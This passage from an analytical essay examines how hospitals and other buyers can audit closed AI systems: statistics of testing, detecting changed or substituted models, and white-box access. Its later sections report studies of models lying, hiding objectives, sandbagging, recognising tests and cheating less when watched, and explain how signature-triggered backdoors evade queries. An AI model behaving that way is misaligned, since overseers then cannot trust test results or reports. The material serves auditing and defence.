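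The access has nevertheless lasted. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). It was the first visit to China by a head of the PCAOB. But access does not ensure that inspectors look hard. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues there is reason to suspect pressure on the inspection programme to overlook faults at the largest audit firms.

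Nobody can measure how much Beijing valued its secrets, so the case cannot prove the condition. The timing is still strong evidence that the threat mattered, because China agreed within two years of the Act after more than a decade of failed talks. But few buyers of AI can threaten a supplier with anything as serious as losing access to the American stock market.

### Treating a refusal as a failed inspection

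US drug law makes the threat more direct. Since 2012 it has deemed a drug adulterated if the factory's owner or operator "delays, denies, or limits an inspection, or refuses to permit entry or inspection", as *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing*, from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains. Selling an adulterated drug across state lines is illegal, so when a company refuses inspection, the FDA can act without first proving that anything is wrong with the drug. The maker of a contaminated drug therefore gains little by refusing, because refusal has the same legal effect as a finding of contamination.

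Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017 (FDA, 2024). Some software counts as a device, so the rule might cover a tool that orders medicines in an American hospital. It is less clear whether the rule would reach a company that supplied only the underlying model. The rule protects inspections by the FDA, not by customers, but a purchasing bloc could copy the idea in its tenders by scoring a supplier that refuses an agreed inspection as if it had failed one.

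### DeepSeek and other AI bans

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected, where they stored it and what they used to train the system. The Garante (2025) gave them 20 days to answer. They replied within two days that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this reply "entirely unsatisfactory", ordered them the same day to stop processing Italian users' data, and opened an investigation.

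The order was based partly on a refusal to disclose information. Datenschutz notizen's *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market* reports that the Garante found several breaches of EU data protection law, including a failure to cooperate with its request for details of the data processing. But the Garante had asked for information about personal data, not for access to the model, so even with complete answers, a hospital would not have learned how often DeepSeek leaves out an allergy.

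The threat did not make the companies answer, at least at first. They offered the chatbot for free and denied that the Garante had authority over them, so both V and p may have looked small. DeepSeek was more cooperative with other regulators. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of its app in February 2025, and the app returned in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. Italy's competition authority opened a separate case because DeepSeek did not adequately warn users that the chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case around the end of 2025, after DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve the warnings.

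Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices within a week of the Italian order. Both cited security, in particular the risk that official data would end up in China. Neither ban responded to a refused inspection, and inspecting the model would not have lifted either one, because an inspection could not change which government has power over the company. Britain ordered Huawei's equipment out of its 5G networks over the same concern, even though a dedicated centre had examined the company's products for years.

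In March 2024 the US House of Representatives barred its staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant because its cybersecurity office feared that House data would leak to cloud services the House had not approved. Microsoft was already working on a version for governments, and in September 2025 the House announced that it would start using Copilot with stronger data protections. The House had objected to where its data might go, not to a refused inspection, and a supplier can change where data goes without revealing how its model works.

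### What refusal costs

Refusing a useful system has drawbacks even when nobody is hurt. If each draft would save a physician three minutes, the hospital loses 10,000 hours a year, about the working time of six physicians. Those hours could go to patients, so the board should weigh them against the injuries it hopes to prevent.

Staff may also use AI despite a ban. *Generative artificial intelligence in primary care* (Blease et al., 2024) surveyed about 1,000 British family doctors, and one in five reported using generative AI in their clinical work. Suppose that after a ban the hospital's physicians write 5% of their letters with chatbots on personal accounts. That makes 10,000 letters a year for which the hospital has no record of the model, the prompt or the draft, and no contract protecting the patient's data. The board would believe it had removed the risk, when the risk remained and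 was harder to monitor. The hospital can reduce such use by offering an approved tool, and it can check network traffic for the rest.

A banned model can also be built into another product. The hospital might refuse a developer's model and then buy records software that uses it, much as Groningen's hospital received OpenAI's model through Epic. Transcription and billing companies may use it too. When the US Congress excluded Huawei and other Chinese telecoms equipment makers from federal purchasing in 2018, it also barred agencies from contracting with companies that use such equipment. The hospital could likewise require every software vendor to name the models in its product and give notice before changing them, though it would still rely on the vendors' word.

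Each supplier a customer excludes also leaves it with fewer to choose from. If three of four vendors refuse inspection and the hospital excludes them, the fourth can raise its price, and it may have a worse product. If all four refuse, the hospital has to do without the tool or accept one it can't inspect. Suppliers can foresee this, which lowers their estimate of p, so a customer's threat depends on having an alternative.

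### Switching to an open-weight model

The most obvious alternative for the hospital is an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the weights. The hospital can run such a model on its own servers, so patient records need not leave the building and the model changes only when the hospital changes it. The hospital can also give an auditor white-box access without anyone's permission. A foreign government can cut off a hosted model, but not a copy the hospital already holds. This option also makes the hospital's threat to leave a closed supplier more credible.

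Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) calculated from general benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a wider gap in cybersecurity.

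A three-month lag probably matters little for discharge letters. The closed model GPT-4o was almost a year old when Groningen's researchers tested it in April 2025, so it was already well behind the best models of its day. But benchmark scores do not measure how often a model leaves out an allergy, so the hospital would have to test the open model on its own records. It would also need costly hardware and staff to run and secure the system. If it rents an open-weight model from a hosting company instead, it must again trust someone else about which version is running and what happens to the data.

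Even with the weights, the hospital does not know how the developer made them. Most developers of open-weight models keep their training data private, so an auditor still lacks much of the outside-the-box access that would show which faults to look for. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of ordinary tests. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, it did so in about 27%. CrowdStrike could not establish the cause, but filters on DeepSeek's website could not explain the difference, because CrowdStrike had run the model itself.

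A dishonest developer could also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden fault that appears only when an input contains a trigger known to the attacker. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that some simple kinds of model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even if the tester has the weights and the training data. The proof does not cover large language models, but it shows that access to the weights is not always enough to find a backdoor. Running a Chinese model locally would therefore address concerns about data flowing to China, but not concerns about backdoors.

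The hospital would also have less recourse if the model failed. Developers typically release open weights under licences that disclaim liability, and the hospital would have no service contract with the developer to enforce and no supplier to call.

An open-weight model would help the border agency and the city much less. The agency could build its own scoring software, but it would still lack the foreign state's data on travellers, which is probably what makes the scores useful. Even if the city ran its own excellent ranking system, its residents would still be using the platform.

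## How much can testing from the outside show?

An organisation that keeps using a closed system can still learn about it from its outputs. The hospital's supplier lets it submit any patient record and read the draft summary, so the hospital can run as many tests as it can afford. Its board wants to know whether fewer than one summary in 10,000 contains a harmful omission, and the number of tests needed to find out is easy to calculate.

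### How many clean tests the board needs

Suppose each draft has the same probability p of containing a harmful omission, whatever happens in the other drafts. The probability that n drafts contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the hospital tests n drafts and finds no harmful omission, it cannot conclude that p is zero. It can rule out any value of p so high that a clean result would have been unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, when n is large,

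p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n clean tests, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one in a million takes 3 million, as many summaries as the hospital produces in 15 years.

The 95% means that a model exactly at the board's limit would pass such a test only one time in 20. But good models would often fail too. A model twice as safe as the board requires would average 1.5 harmful omissions in 30,000 drafts and pass only 22% of the time. The hospital can allow one harmful omission if it tests about 47,400 drafts instead. A model ten times as safe as required would pass this longer test 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the shorter one.

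The hospital has to choose between these tests in advance. If it starts with 30,000 drafts and extends the test to 47,400 only after finding one failure, a model at the limit can pass at either stage, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

All these figures are based on the presumption that the model is unsafe until tests show otherwise. Cen and Alur compare the choice of presumption in an audit to the burden of proof in a court. If the board presumed the model safe and required proof of harm, 300 clean drafts would not overturn that presumption, even though they show only that the failure rate is below one in 100.

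### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Aircraft engineers met this problem decades ago, when regulators required some flight systems to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer with no other knowledge should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without failure. They put the probability that it will run for another t hours at

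t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer must already have watched it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, after 30,000 summaries without a harmful omission, the hospital has an even chance of seeing its first in the next 30,000, which is about eight weeks of normal use.

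Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of more than a million years before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They also tried extrapolating from the bugs already found. For one program, they forecast that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

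The hospital's limit is much easier to test. British nuclear guidelines of the time let engineers assume a failure rate no lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. But the hospital's model also orders medicines, and the board might want fatal orders to be rarer than one in a million. If a pharmacist needed ten minutes to check each order, the 3 million tests needed would take 500,000 hours, or about a year's work for 300 people.

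### Ways to need fewer tests

An overseer usually knows something about a system before testing it. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's model, earlier evidence counts as tests already passed, so a hospital with evidence worth 20,000 clean summaries would need only 10,000 of its own. Evidence that strong is hard to find. If a development method has produced five good systems out of five, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the sixth will be good at six in seven. Records such as the supplier's internal tests could justify more confidence, but the supplier refuses to show them. Results from other hospitals could help if they use the same model and prompt on similar patients.

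The hospital could also introduce the model in stages. At first, physicians would check every draft against the record and count the harmful omissions they correct. This would test the model on real inputs and cover 30,000 drafts in eight weeks. But if the true rate were one in 1,000, those drafts would contain about 30 harmful omissions, and patients would depend on the physicians to notice them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that some systems might enter service under a less strict requirement. They add that this is a political decision about acceptable risk, and that technical evidence should not be stretched to justify it.

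Automated testing is the most promising way to run more tests. Butler and Finelli conceded that testers could verify even extreme reliability in a system that handles few inputs, if they could run it much faster than in normal use. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that normally receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing. The hospital's model handles about 550 records a day. At ten cents a draft, 30,000 test drafts would cost $3,000.

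Marking the drafts costs far more than producing them. At ten minutes each, clinicians would need 5,000 hours, about a year's work for three physicians. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very large tests feasible, and that the doubts were now about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether an output is right. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone will pay for.

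### What the 3/n rule assumes

Software such as OmitEHR could read the drafts first and pass the suspicious ones to clinicians. The hospital would have to measure how much the software misses, perhaps by deleting important items from good summaries and counting how many deletions it flags. If it catches 90% of harmful omissions and misses the rest at random, the hospital needs about 33,300 clean drafts instead of 30,000. The problem is worse if the software consistently misses one kind of omission. For example, if it never flags a missing allergy that appears only in a scanned letter, even a million clean drafts would not show whether such allergies are being left out.

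The test records must also resemble the ones the model will process in use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another. The hospital should therefore draw its test records at random from its own recent discharges. Even then, a good average can hide a bad result for a small group. If 2% of patients are on dialysis, 30,000 random records include about 600 of theirs, and a clean result for those 600 shows only that the rate for dialysis patients is below one in 200.

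Repeating a record adds less information than testing a new one. A hospital that runs 3,000 records ten times each gets 30,000 drafts. But if omissions depend mainly on how a record is written, the hospital has learned little more than it would from running each record once, which would support a limit of one in 1,000. The 3/n rule also assumes that test records get the same treatment as real ones, which may not hold if the supplier or the model can recognise a test.

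### Has the model changed?

A clean result applies only to the version the hospital tested. In August 2025 a routing error began sending some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers, one of several bugs that made Claude's answers worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at the peak. If one in 100 misrouted discharge summaries had contained a harmful omission, these alone would have raised the hospital's overall rate of harmful omissions to 16 in 10,000 at the peak. A contract requiring notice of updates would not have helped, because Anthropic had not intended the change.

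Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a cheap way to check whether two services run the same model. The tester sends both services the same prompts several times and measures the similarity of each pair of answers by counting the positions where their text matches. The tester then calculates

average similarity within A + average similarity within B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

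If both services run the same model, the result should be close to zero. To see whether a larger value could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones.

In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4% of the time. One common alteration was *quantization*, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each a Llama model offered by a particular company. Eleven differed from the weights published by Meta, Llama's developer, and each audit cost less than $1. All of Together AI's endpoints passed; the paper discloses that Liang co-founded the company. A different model is not always worse, and on a coding test the size of the difference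 only moderately predicted the gap in accuracy.

The hospital has no reference copy of its closed model, but it can check whether the model's answers change over time. Each week it could resubmit the same 25 records ten times each, at a cost of $25, and compare the new drafts with those from the first week. If the test had a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, the hospital would investigate one about every two years. The test would not show whether the service ran the advertised model to begin with.

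Other tests are cheaper and more sensitive, but need more access. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send a model the single letter "x" and record the probabilities it assigns to possible next words or word fragments. Small shifts in the averages can reveal a single step of further training, and hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year. The team monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. When it asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details. Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned the probabilities.

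The team's 2026 method needs only the text. It looks for prompts on which the model's two most likely first words are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the weights can change which one the model produces. To find them, Chauvin and colleagues send random prompts three times each at the lowest randomness setting and keep those that produce more than one answer. For most commercial services this takes fewer than 1,500 requests, and monitoring then costs about a thirtieth as much as with earlier text-only methods. A hospital that reaches its model only through records software may be unable to send such prompts or control the randomness.

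Substitution is harder to detect when a provider uses another model for only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that Gao's test did no better than chance when a quantized copy supplied 20% of the answers. The hospital's weekly check might therefore have missed a fault like Anthropic's, which affected 16% of requests at its worst. A dishonest provider could also recognise common test questions and send only those to the advertised model. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-based method then available could reliably catch a determined provider.

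More recent tests do better in some cases. Differences in honest providers' settings tend to shift all of a model's answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. *API-TAIL* (2026) corrects for the overall shift, then counts the answers that remain improbable under the advertised model. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, it detected the substitution of 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It wrongly flagged ordinary honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. But in one test setting, it never detected that a tenth of the answers came from the previous release of the same model, even with 400 requests. It also needs the advertised model's weights, so the hospital could not use it on a closed model.

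A customer who buys a closed model through a reseller can compare the reseller's service with the official one to check for a substituted model. *KBF* (2026), which uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint, detected all 155 substitutions in its trials and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 endpoints from unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a fingerprint check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

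An alarm shows the hospital that something changed, but not what changed or whether patients are at risk. Strictly, the hospital should then start its 30,000 tests again. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about bug fixes, which can introduce worse faults than the ones they remove. The endpoints that Chauvin's team monitored in 2025 averaged 0.86 suspected changes a year. At that rate, the hospital would have to repeat all its tests about every 14 months.

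### Permission to test

A supplier can make testing harder without forbidding it. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens (words or parts of words) of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers used them through OpenRouter. This blocked the one-token test on OpenRouter, but not on OpenAI's own service.

Contracts can restrict testing more directly. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 forbade users to extract output automatically, try to discover the models' underlying components, or get around rate limits and safety measures. Such terms protect against distillation and abuse, but if read broadly they could also cover an auditor who submits 30,000 records by script. Oracle's database licences long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without the company's consent. A hospital bound by a similar clause could test its model but not warn other hospitals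 about what it found.

A tester who breaks a supplier's terms of service may lose access. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform, and accused them of collecting data without authorisation. The risk of prosecution in the United States has fallen. In 2020 a federal court concluded that researchers would not break the main anti-hacking law by testing job sites with fake profiles, even though the sites' terms prohibited it. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Neither decision stops a company from closing an account or suing for breach of contract.

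*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith testers who disclose flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. Companies could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies, so that they do not choose their own critics. A company could still withdraw a voluntary promise, so a law would protect testers better.

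The hospital can ask for a contract clause that allows automated tests up to an agreed volume and lets it share the results with regulators and other customers. The clause would also require the supplier to keep a dated version of the model available while the hospital tests the next one. None of this exposes the supplier's secrets, so it should be much easier to get than a right to inspect.

### Claims that outside testing can support

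A claim of safety needs more detail. The hospital might report that in October it ran 33,300 randomly chosen records through a named version of the tool, and that reviewers who catch 90% of harmful omissions found none. It could be 95% confident that fewer than one unedited draft in 10,000 contains a harmful omission. The claim would not cover the model's orders or small groups of patients, and it would lapse if the weekly comparison triggered an alarm. If the hospital tested only 3,000 records and reviewers who miss nothing found no harmful omissions, it could claim a rate below one in 1,000. That would still allow up to 200 harmful omissions a year in the drafts, and the board would have to decide whether it could trust physicians to catch at least 180 of them.

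The city needs a much smaller sample because the failure it worries about is common. If it asks 400 randomly chosen residents whether they saw a flood warning and 60% say yes, the true share is probably between 55% and 65%. To find out which districts the warning missed, it would need a similar sample in each one. A drill would give the city an estimate before a real flood, though the platform might rank a real warning differently.

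The border agency can only compare scores with what its officers later find. Since officers mostly question travellers with high scores, the agency would also have to question some low-scoring travellers at random. If it questioned 3,000 of them and found no smugglers, it could claim that fewer than one in 1,000 low-scoring travellers is a smuggler, provided questioning reliably exposes smuggling. The agency cannot find out how the system would score a kind of traveller who has not yet arrived, because the foreign state refuses to score invented travellers.

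## What can outputs alone not reveal?

The hospital's 30,000 clean drafts put an upper bound on the rate of harmful omissions only if the model leaves things out as often in tests as it does in daily use. That is probably true of ordinary mistakes, but not if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, or if someone has planted a fault that appears only on a secret signal. Outputs can also show that an answer is wrong, but not whether the model misread the record or withheld something it had read correctly. An auditor with white-box access might do better on these problems, and researchers have begun to measure by how much.

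### How much access each question needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated auditors with different resources. Each auditor was a *probe*, a small neural network that receives information about the model under audit and learns to answer one question about it. The researchers varied how many queries the probe could use, how large it was and how much of the model it could see. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's final answer. The next level added the numerical score behind that answer, and further levels added the model's *hidden layers*, the stages of computation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The team ran every combination 64 times. If two combinations worked equally well, an auditor could trade one resource for another.

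Internal access hardly helped the probe measure fairness. The probe had to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The team trained 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. For all but the smallest probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from average outputs, so an auditor mainly needs enough outputs to average.

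If the border agency suspects that the foreign system gives travellers of one nationality higher scores, it can run this kind of audit by comparing the thousands of scores it already holds. It would still have to find out whether those travellers pose a higher risk.

Outputs were useless for catching a developer who cheats during the audit. Suppose an auditor asks a lender how its model treats an applicant whom the model would reject. The lender instead sends back the model's answer for a similar applicant whom it would accept. Goyal and colleagues tested how well a probe could tell such substituted answers from honest ones. They measured its success by *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen dishonest answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

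With only the model's yes-or-no predictions, the probes scored about 0.50 however many queries they had, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. On average, the numerical score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the layer nearest the input added 0.05, and the middle layer added almost nothing, so full access brought the average to only about 0.69. A dishonest developer could also falsify the hidden layers it hands over, though a consistent set of layers is much harder to fake than a single answer. An auditor without access to the hidden layers could instead send the same inputs through an ordinary customer's account and compare the answers, though the simulation did not include this option.

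Both experiments used small classifiers with five input features and artificial data, so the figures may not carry over to a language model with billions of weights. To study lies, the team used four open-weight language models of 24 to 72 billion weights. Hidden instructions told each model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

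A lie-detection probe trained on 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layer scored 0.90. One trained on only 100 transcripts but with access to the hidden layer nearest the output scored 0.92, and combining that layer with 3,000 transcripts raised the score to 0.98. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a supplier could provide most of the benefit of access by revealing one layer. The benefit varied by model, though. Using only the text of the replies, the probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access that suits one model may not suit another.

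These probes were trained on only one kind of lie, then tested on others, such as a model claiming not to know an answer because the user had announced a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on the unfamiliar ones. At 0.67, a detector shown one lie and one honest reply picks out the lie two times in three. When a model under pressure gave a different answer from the one it gave in neutral conditions, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More transcripts often made the probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probes learned details specific to the lies in their training data.

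An auditor seldom knows in advance what kind of lie to look for, so 0.67 is probably a better guide to real audits than 0.99. Other methods might do better with the same access, since the results depend on how well the team designed its probes. Goyal and colleagues conclude that audit rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose. A customer can apply the same reasoning when negotiating with a supplier. If the hospital cares mainly about omissions, permission to run tens of thousands of tests is more useful to it than access to the weights.

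### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor may not know what question to ask. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. The aim was to exploit flaws in the *reward model*, the software that scores a model's answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that the reward model favoured chocolate. The researchers also trained it not to admit its aim.

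In one auditing game, four teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not. This is the best-known evidence that black-box auditors miss things, but it comes from a single game with one black-box team. Because that team lacked both the weights and the training data, its failure does not show which mattered more. The data included documents describing the reward model's flaws, which would have been a large clue.

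Internal access helped less in a later game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor et al., 2025), one team trained models to underperform deliberately, or *sandbag*, and another team tried to identify them. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models well. Even with internal access, the auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the ordinary ones.

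*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the game thousands of times. The researchers trained each copy of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They used two methods to instil each behaviour and two to discourage the model from confessing it, which produced 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

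Using ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write varied passages, which the model under audit continued as plain text, outside its usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the model's activations raised success slightly on the models that were easiest to audit, from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on the models with the strongest training against confession. In the most difficult group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

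AuditBench suggests that auditors do not always need the weights, but the hospital could not use its best tools. One has the model continue plain text, which chat services seldom let customers do. In another, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, this has not been generally available to outside users of Claude models since Opus 4.6. The hospital can only submit patient records, so it has even less access than the agent using ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that deliberately instilled behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge by accident in training.

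### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Some models mention that they might be in a test in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before answering. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited this reasoning in OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed passages about a possible test. In a separate comparison, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. Customers cannot run this experiment because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

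Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal that the model thinks it is being tested. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%. Anthropic also reported that the later Mythos 5 showed significant evaluation awareness and didn't always put it into words.

More recent models more often show signs of recognising a test and changing their behaviour because of it. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for reading activations reviewed transcripts of the company's behavioural tests, and in 43% of them it found signs that the model regarded the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The figure was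 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema points out that the system card gives little indication of whether the model's choices became better or worse, or by how much.

One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The comparison used one test environment, and peralice calls the findings, which came from a couple of days' work, very tentative. In June 2026 Anthropic had reported only modest effects on behaviour for another model, Claude Sonnet 5, although its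 activations appeared to differ between tests and real use.

Recognising a test can also make a model's results look worse or make them irrelevant. A model that believes it is in a simulation may take dangerous actions it would otherwise avoid, and Anthropic now measures this. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that this model sometimes recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers, so its score partly measured how well it could find the answer key.

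A simple calculation shows how much weight a clean result loses. The result favours the view that a model is safe by the ratio

P(clean result if safe) / P(clean result if unsafe)

Suppose a safe model would almost always pass the hospital's test, and an unsafe one would pass 5% of the time. A safe model is then about 20 times as likely to pass as an unsafe one (1/0.05). Now suppose there is a 30% chance that an unsafe model would recognise the test and behave well throughout. Its chance of passing rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%, and the ratio drops to about 3. Further tests barely help, because even after a million clean drafts the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

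For discharge summaries, the hospital can largely avoid this problem by having clinicians grade drafts that the model has already written for that day's patients, because there is then no test for the model to recognise. Orders are harder to test, because the hospital can't put real patients at risk to find out whether the model will order a fatal dose. It would have to build a simulated ward, and the model might detect the simulation.

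Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects every black-box result. It wants them to have access to the model's full reasoning, its activations and a version in which the developer has suppressed the model's recognition of tests. Anthropic has used such versions and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo Research evaluates models for deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, but the o3 experiment supports its main point. The argument is strongest for models that act on their own and could gain from deceiving an evaluator, and much weaker for a risk score computed by conventional statistical software, which does not reason about tests.

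### Faults that no query will find

A planted fault can escape every test even if the model cannot recognise a test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that someone who controls training can add a backdoor to any model, and that no efficient tester who only sends queries will find it. This result is broader than the one discussed earlier for open-weight models, which showed that backdoors can survive inspection of the weights in some simple models.

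The method uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that software can easily verify. The attacker adds a component that checks every input for a valid signature. The model answers normally unless the component finds one, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. To see any difference, a tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible with a good scheme. Running more queries without a valid signature would not help the tester find the backdoor.

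The foreign state could give its own intelligence officers low scores by hiding a signature in their booking data. A secret list of passport numbers would work almost as well. The border agency would see a few unremarkable low scores among thousands, and questioning low-scoring travellers at random would almost certainly miss the officers.

The proof shows that such a backdoor is possible, not that any supplier has planted one. A commercial supplier has little reason to sabotage a hospital's discharge letters, though a dishonest employee or a hacker might. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, but only if the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical patterns. Nobody has proved anything similar for discharge letters.

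### The case for judging a system by its outputs

An allergy missing from a draft harms a patient in the same way whether the model overlooked it or concealed it. The hospital's board set its limit on harmful omissions rather than bad motives, so it can check much of what it cares about by reading drafts. Some serious misconduct also shows up in behaviour. The British institute's testers discovered Mythos 5's unauthorised actions by examining what the model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these actions occurred in 9 of 43 runs. However, the testers had more freedom than a customer because they used the model without its usual safeguards.

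Methods for reading a model's internals are also unreliable. One tool in AuditBench altered the model's activations to make it more honest. The auditing agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent spent time investigating them. Other tools revealed useful clues that the agent failed to interpret. Anthropic's method translates activations into written descriptions for a Claude-based investigator to read, so the investigator could mistake a translation error for a fact about the model.

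Even a good internal detector would raise many false alarms. One with an AUROC of 0.98 might catch 90% of lies and wrongly flag 5% of honest replies. If 20 of the hospital's 200,000 summaries a year contained a deliberate omission, it would flag 18 of them along with about 10,000 honest summaries. Clinicians could still use it to decide which drafts to read first, but an alarm would not prove that the model had lied.

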